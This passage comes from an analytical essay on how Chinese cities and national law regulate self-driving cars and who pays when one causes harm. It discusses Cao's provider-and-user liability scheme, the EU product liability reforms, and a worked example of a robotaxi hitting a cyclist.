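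Some districts have gone further than the city. Pingshan's measures, in force since 11 May 2026, allow pilot programs to charge fares for rides in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Cao highlighted this kind of district management. But if Shenzhen ever opens the whole city, the city government will write the detailed rules, and the districts will probably matter less. Commercial operation has advanced more slowly than his fourth point suggests, since the revised regulations still only let the city "explore" it.

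### What a car must prove

Cao is not known to have proposed a safety standard for self-driving cars. He discusses simulation as a testing method, but doesn't specify how well a car should perform or whom it should be compared with.

China has since adopted a mandatory safety standard for L3 and L4 systems. The industry ministry's draft became final on 30 July 2026 as GB 44721-2026, and manufacturers must comply from 1 July 2027. The standard covers passenger and goods vehicles but not automated parking, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). TechNode reports that it replaces a voluntary standard from 2024.

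The benchmark is a human driver. By the ministry's account, summarised in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver, which is close to Britain's "careful and competent" one. The manufacturer has to show this in three ways:

1. Inspectors review how the company manages safety throughout the life of the car, including after sale.
2. They examine a safety file, in which the company sets out the hazards and its evidence that the car can handle them.
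3. The car goes through confirmation tests on a track, on the road and in simulation.

An L3 car must also monitor whether its driver is fit to take over. A system that detects closed eyes could sound the alarm earlier or stop the car, instead of handing control to a sleeping driver.

The law firm Sidley examined an AI translation of the draft in *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*. Its main complaint is that the draft uses words such as "reasonable", "appropriate" and "sufficient" throughout without defining them. The few numerical criteria apply mostly to L3, where the draft ties a car's permitted speed to how well its sensors and brakes perform. The L4 requirements are much shorter, although an L4 car has no human to take over. Sidley also points out that Chinese authorities, unlike American ones, must approve a model before it goes on sale, so unclear wording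 gives officials a lot of discretion.

Loose wording has some advantages. Engineers can tune a car to pass a fixed list of tests, and an exact rule written for today's sensors may exclude a better design tomorrow. But confirmation tests, such as checking that a car brakes for a dummy pedestrian at a crossing, can't establish on their own that it crashes less often than an attentive driver. Approval will therefore depend heavily on how critically the inspectors read the safety file.

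The standard is also less ambitious than the government's own plans. In September 2026 nine central agencies published an industry plan to 2030 with the goal of making self-driving cars substantially safer than human drivers.

### What the draft traffic law would change

The August 2026 draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law defines a self-driving car as one that continuously and automatically performs the entire driving task in place of the driver, within the conditions it was designed for. A function that helps the driver with part of the task is driver assistance. The law would treat a car as an ordinary car if it has only driver assistance or if its self-driving function is off.

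Shenzhen's three types would thus matter less in national law than whether the system was driving at the time. Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised the government on these provisions, told Sixth Tone that the distinction lets consumers judge what a car can do and what they remain responsible for. Carmakers had been accused of using the term "intelligent driving" to pass off driver assistance as self-driving. The definition is clear enough for L2 cars, where a driver who dozes off would still legally be driving. It is less helpful for L3 cars, because they do all the driving until they alert the driver to take over, and Zheng concedes that the draft doesn't settle who is responsible during the handover.

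The draft would make market access depend on a test of whether the car obeys traffic rules. The Ministry of Public Security is preparing a separate mandatory standard for this test and published a draft of that standard for comment in September. Manufacturers would then have to show the industry ministry that a car is safe, and show a qualified testing institution that it gives way, stops and turns as the law requires.

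Under the draft, a registered car could drive itself anywhere that meets the conditions it was designed for. Shenzhen confines driverless cars to areas that its traffic police choose. If the draft passed unchanged, a manufacturer might argue that a car approved for city streets in the rain needs no further permission for a particular street. Shenzhen could perhaps keep its restriction by using its power to adapt national law, but an ordinary city would find that harder. The draft is not yet law, and the public comment period ended on 26 September.

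### City experiments or national rules

Yu and colleagues make the fullest case for letting cities regulate first. They argue that the technology is immature, that there have been too few commercial services and court cases to learn from, and that a national law would have to fit with the rules on insurance, product quality, mapping and crime. A city can correct a mistake quickly and limit the damage. They also want cities to compete for companies by regulating more lightly. Baidu and Huawei, which both have a stake in self-driving cars, paid for part of their research. That is a reason to be wary of the argument for lighter regulation, though it doesn't refute the argument that there is too little experience to learn from.

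Shenzhen's record shows both effects. When the city's transport bureau proposed revising its testing rules, it explained that it had studied Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, where companies were already testing cars with nobody inside. It sensibly borrowed some of its proposals. Companies would start on simple roads and work up through four grades of difficulty, and a first application for driverless passenger tests could cover at most ten cars.

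The bureau also proposed to relax the safety record required before a company can add cars to its fleet. Previously, any accident for which the test car was partly responsible counted against the company. Under the proposal, only accidents for which the car was mainly or fully responsible would count. The bureau described this as lowering the threshold for applicants. The change may be harmless, since minor shared-fault collisions are common in heavy traffic, but a city worried about falling behind its rivals is in a poor position to judge whether it is.

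The main argument for national rules is consistency. Shanghai initially requires one remote safety operator for each driverless test car and can later allow one operator to oversee up to three, while Jiangmen allows three from the start. There may be a good reason for the difference, but operators can't watch more cars at once in Jiangmen than in Shanghai. Companies also have to repeat tests when they move to another city, though mutual recognition of test results reduces this burden. Since 2022, Shenzhen has accepted test records from elsewhere if the company also declares that its tests in Shenzhen will be safe.

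National rules seem right for the car itself, because its brakes and software are the same in every city. Cities have a better claim to decide which roads to open, at what hours and to how many cars. They may also know of dangers that a national test might miss. For example, Chongqing, which is built on mountains, passed a law in September 2026 that requires manufacturers to assess their cars on steep slopes, sharp curves, bridges and tunnels, and in rain and fog.

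A city's experiments help the rest of the country only if others can see the results. Shanghai requires companies to suspend the activity after a serious crash, report it within 24 hours and submit an analysis within five days, but these reports go to the city's own working group. Sidley mentions allegations that Chinese authorities have censored reports of deadly crashes involving self-driving cars. If that is true, a city could approve a car without knowing why it had caused a fatal crash elsewhere.

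## Who should pay when a self-driving car causes harm?

Cao's liability article starts from the position that when a self-driving car hits someone, the law must give the victim fair and effective relief, even if the car had every permit it needed. He sees two obstacles to this. It can be hard to identify who is responsible for a machine that acts without direct human control, and to prove fault, defect or causation when nobody can fully explain or predict what the machine does.

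Some people conclude that AI needs a new liability system. Cao disagrees, and his argument runs roughly like this:

1. However autonomous an AI system is, someone developed it and someone put it into use.
2. Liability should fall on whoever creates or controls the risk.
3. These people form two groups, providers and users, and the members of each group can divide a loss among themselves by contract.
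4. As AI systems become more autonomous, users control less, so their duty of care shrinks.
5. Providers should therefore bear more of the liability, under a product liability law updated for AI.

It isn't obvious that liability should depend so heavily on control. In Germany, a car's keeper has to pay even without having done anything wrong, and one common justification is that the keeper benefits from the car and can insure it. The same reasoning could apply to a taxi company that earns fares from self-driving cars but can't control how they drive.

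### The car as a legal person

One proposal is to make the AI system a legal person, like a company, so that the car itself would owe the compensation. Cao considers this morally unnecessary and legally troublesome. He worries mainly that people would use the machine's legal status to escape their own liability, which he calls a possible "legal black hole". For example, a taxi company could register each car as a separate legal person with no assets, and an injured cyclist who won a lawsuit against the car would collect nothing.

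In *人工智能机器人的法律责任*, a Chinese translation of part of his book on robots and the law, the American lawyer John Frank Weaver (2019) would give AI legal personality only for accidents in which no human was at fault and the product had no defect. The AI would then pay from insurance or a reserve fund. Shi (石冠彬, 2019), in *人工智能民事主体资格论*, compares such a fund to a company's registered capital and thinks it could work for self-driving cars, but sees no urgency while existing law is adequate.

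In both versions, some person or company has to provide the money. A legislature can require that without making the car a legal person, as Britain did when it made the insurer pay first. Cao therefore seems right about legal personality, but Weaver has identified the hardest case for Cao's scheme, an accident in which nobody was careless and nothing was defective.

### The "high-risk" label

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and concentrates on supervising the "high-risk" ones. An earlier draft from EU legislators applied no-fault liability to AI with a similar "high-risk" label. Cao regards this as a category mistake, because the label identifies systems that need supervision, whereas no-fault liability traditionally applies to unusually dangerous things and activities, such as using explosives. A "high-risk" system, such as a good robotaxi,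 may be safer than the human activity it replaces.

Other scholars share this objection. Xu (徐榕岭, 2025) argues in *人工智能侵权立法中的归责逻辑冲突与矫正* that tying compensation to risk levels confuses administrative law with tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs. Wu also denies, in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, that a "high-risk" label alone can justify strict liability.

By contrast, *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计*, an article on who should be liable for AI in use, supports tying liability to risk level. It proposes no-fault liability for high-risk AI, a presumption of fault for limited-risk AI, and ordinary fault liability for the rest. It argues that this would compensate victims fully and spread the technology's risks fairly.

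Cao has a good argument against using the label, but a weaker one against no-fault liability for cars. Chinese traffic law already makes the vehicle's side compensate a blameless pedestrian or cyclist, even if the driver was not careless. If robotaxis crash less often than human drivers, their owners will pay less often under the same rule, so being safer is no reason to exempt them from it.

### Nilsson and the negligent robot

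In December 2017, Oscar Nilsson was riding his motorcycle in San Francisco near a self-driving car that Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was testing with a person in the driver's seat. Nilsson said the car began to change lanes, he rode forward, and the car swerved back and knocked him down. Cruise said he had been riding between two lanes of traffic and moved into the car's lane.

Cao says Nilsson's negligence claim may have been the first formal accusation of careless driving against a robot. Nilsson and General Motors settled, so no court ruled on the claim.

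Cao rejects such claims because he thinks negligence concerns human conduct and the human mind behind it, even though modern courts judge it by increasingly objective standards. He accepts that courts will have to assess the behaviour of driving systems more and that of drivers less, but he wants them to ask whether the product was defective.

The rival idea is a "reasonable robot" standard, modelled on the "reasonable person" standard that courts use to judge human carelessness. Abbott, in *The Reasonable Robot*, is its best-known advocate. A court would ask whether the machine had driven as well as a reasonable driver would have and, if not, make its supplier pay. The great attraction of this standard is that it concerns driving, so a judge can apply it without reading any code. For example, a judge can recognise bad driving if a car moves back into a lane that a motorcycle has already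 entered.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, recommend objective standards because AI has no intentions in the human sense. They also deny that the programs are the responsible actors. A court could therefore judge the car's behaviour by an external standard, without pretending that the software has a mind, and make a company pay.

Cao could accept much of this by counting a car as defective if it drives worse than a competent human. His approach might also be better for victims, because a court applying product liability could still find a defect when the car drove as well as a careful person but a simple software fix would have prevented the crash. Under a pure negligence standard, the supplier would owe nothing in that case.

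### The taxi company as employer

If a taxi driver injures someone at work, the employer normally pays. Some scholars would also make a company pay if it replaced its drivers with software, because the software does the same job. Cao objects that they consider only what the technology replaces and ignore who creates and controls the risk. He writes that someone injured by a malfunctioning automated machine in a factory would seek compensation from the machine's manufacturer and wouldn't treat the factory as the machine's employer.

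The factory example is less helpful than it looks, because an injured person might well sue the factory too, for poor maintenance or a missing guard. A taxi company also controls much of the risk, since it decides how many cars to run, when to clean their sensors and whether to send them out in a storm. The victim can also identify the taxi company from the name on the car door, but may have to trace several contracts to find the company that wrote the faulty code.

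Cao would still hold the taxi company liable in some cases. Users keep duties such as monitoring and maintaining the system, and a company that neglected them would be at fault. But a victim may find it hard to learn what happened in the depot. *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计* recommends a "one-stop" principle, under which victims don't have to pursue one company after another along the supply chain, and argues that the developer should not be the first to be held liable. That is a better argument for making the taxi company pay first than any comparison between software and employees.

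The line between providers and users is also blurred in the taxi business, because the company that develops the driving software may run the taxis too.

### Repairing product liability

Product liability is central to Cao's own scheme. He says the law needs to reform the concept of a product, the definition of a producer, and the rules on defects, the kinds of damage that count, causation and the burden of proof, but he doesn't say how to rewrite any of them.

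China's existing law makes a producer pay for harm caused by a defect even if it was careful, but the victim generally has to prove the defect. The producer is also not liable if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. Both limits are serious for driving software. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026), which argues against strict liability for all AI harm, concedes how hard it may be to prove a defect in a neural network made of billions of inscrutable numbers. Even with full access to the network, experts might disagree about what a defect is. If a system fails to recognise one cyclist in ten million, the manufacturer and that cyclist will disagree about whether it is defective.

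*人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应*, a Chinese article on AI and tort law, proposes making designers liable without fault and reversing the burden of proof for design defects, so that the producer must show its design was sound. Wu opposes any expansion of product liability and prefers fault-based liability, which lets courts look closely at what each party did. But an injured cyclist trying to prove fault can't investigate how a company trained its software.

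Cao points to the EU as an example of reform, and its new Product Liability Directive of 2024 does address the problem of proof. It counts software as a product and its developer as a manufacturer, who also answers for defects introduced by later updates. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume one in three other situations:

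- The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- The product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the victim has shown that a defect is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. Driving into a plainly visible cyclist on a dry afternoon would probably count as an obvious malfunction. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies only to products placed on the market after that date. The 1985 directive still applies to robotaxis already in use.

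Cao expected a second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, to clarify the responsibilities of AI users. It would have helped victims prove that someone's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. The European Commission dropped the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU has therefore reformed provider liability but left most of user liability, the other side of Cao's scheme, to national law.

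### Insurance

Cao also considers replacing liability with insurance or a public fund that pays victims no matter who was at fault, as some countries do for injuries at work or from vaccines. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes such schemes as a "net" that pays victims quickly without attributing fault. Cao thinks replacing liability is too radical at this early stage of AI. He wants insurance to supplement liability, sees no need for a dedicated AI insurance policy, and warns that compulsory insurance could slow the spread of useful technology.

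A fund that pays for every crash and never recovers the money gives a manufacturer less reason to fix its software, which supports Cao's view. Recourse against the manufacturer largely solves this, because the victim gets paid at once and the manufacturer still has to pay later. His warning about compulsory insurance has little force for cars, whose owners already have to buy it.

### Shenzhen's chain and the national draft

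Shenzhen's 2022 regulations require a car's driver to compensate the victim if the car is responsible for an accident, according to the Shenzhen Justice Bureau's English text. If a fully automated car has no driver, its owner and manager must pay. Whoever has paid can then claim from the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the damage.

This works reasonably well for a taxi company, which has lawyers and insurers. It is hard on the owner of an L3 car, who may have to pay for a crash that the software caused and then prove the defect in a claim against the carmaker. The car must record at least the 90 seconds before an accident, including its driving mode and video, but the regulations require storage for only 30 days. A driver who spends six weeks in hospital might find the best evidence gone unless someone has preserved it.

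Under the draft revision of the national Road Traffic Safety Law, the manufacturer or importer must "accept handling" by the authorities if a car breaks traffic rules while its self-driving function is active, the Beijing News (2026) reports in *道路交通安全法拟修订*. A manufacturer that believes the violation had nothing to do with the self-driving function has to prove it. Under Shenzhen's 2022 rules, the driver is punished instead, or the owner and manager if the car is driverless.

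Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor whose work on AI product liability Cao cites, supports the change. He told China Youth Daily (2026), in *为自动驾驶划定安全红线*, that it is no longer appropriate to hold the driver responsible when the system is driving. This is very close to Cao's view that liability should shift with control. But the draft doesn't mention the software supplier, whom Cao would count as a provider.

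The draft also covers compensation in much less detail than violations. In Yicai's *自动驾驶将正式入法* (2026), the law professor Zheng Fei says that civil compensation, product liability and criminal responsibility still need further rules. Zhang Li, of the China University of Political Science and Law, thinks it may be too early to write manufacturers, service operators and system developers into the traffic law's rules on compensation. He also criticises the draft for placing duties on companies but not on users, some of whom may drive cars whose safety limits have been hacked or tricked.

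The draft is firmer on insurance than Cao is. It extends compulsory motor insurance to self-driving cars, leaves the details to the State Council (China's cabinet), and encourages manufacturers and owners to buy additional cover. Zheng Fei thinks owners may eventually carry ordinary motor insurance while manufacturers carry product liability insurance.

### A taxi, a cyclist and 500,000 yuan

Suppose a driverless taxi in Shenzhen turns right across a cycle lane and hits a cyclist who has done nothing wrong. Her losses are 500,000 yuan, made up of 120,000 in medical costs and 380,000 for disability and lost income. The taxi is fully registered, so it falls under the 2022 liability rules, which cover only registered cars. Separate rules apply to crashes during testing and demonstration application.

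Compulsory insurance pays first. Under the national limits set in 2020, it covers up to 18,000 yuan of medical costs and 180,000 yuan for disability and related losses. The cyclist therefore receives 198,000 yuan and is still owed 302,000.

Under Shenzhen's rules, the taxi company pays the 302,000 as the car's owner and manager. It must carry third-party insurance, which would cover the sum if the policy is large enough, but the regulations set no minimum. If the company or its insurer can prove a defect, it can recover the 302,000 from the manufacturer. Otherwise, they bear the loss. The cyclist gets her 500,000 either way, without having to prove anything about the software.

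Cao never worked through such a case, and he leaves open whether the traffic law would still require the vehicle's side to compensate a blameless cyclist. He wants to adjust existing liability rules and doesn't call for abolishing this one. If it stays, his scheme protects the cyclist about as well as Shenzhen's does. If liability rests on fault and defects alone, she could be left with 198,000 yuan. The table shows who bears the other 302,000.

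| What the evidence shows | Shenzhen's 2022 rules | Cao's scheme, keeping the traffic rule | Cao's scheme, fault and defects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defect | The taxi company, then the manufacturer through recourse | The manufacturer, directly or through recourse | The manufacturer |
| No provable defect, but careless maintenance | The taxi company | The taxi company | The taxi company |
| No provable defect and no carelessness | The taxi company | The taxi company | The cyclist |

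An EU-style presumption of defect would move some cases from the bottom row to the top, but not those where the manufacturer could show that the software was sound.

Suppose the cyclist had run a red light. If the vehicle's side was not at fault at all, compulsory insurance pays only up to 19,800 yuan, and the taxi company owes at most a tenth of the remaining 480,200. The cyclist would receive no more than 67,820. If the taxi should have seen her and braked, she could receive far more. The police would have to decide whether a car with no driver was at fault. The natural way to do that is to ask what a careful driver would have done, which is very close to the negligence standard Cao wants courts to reject.
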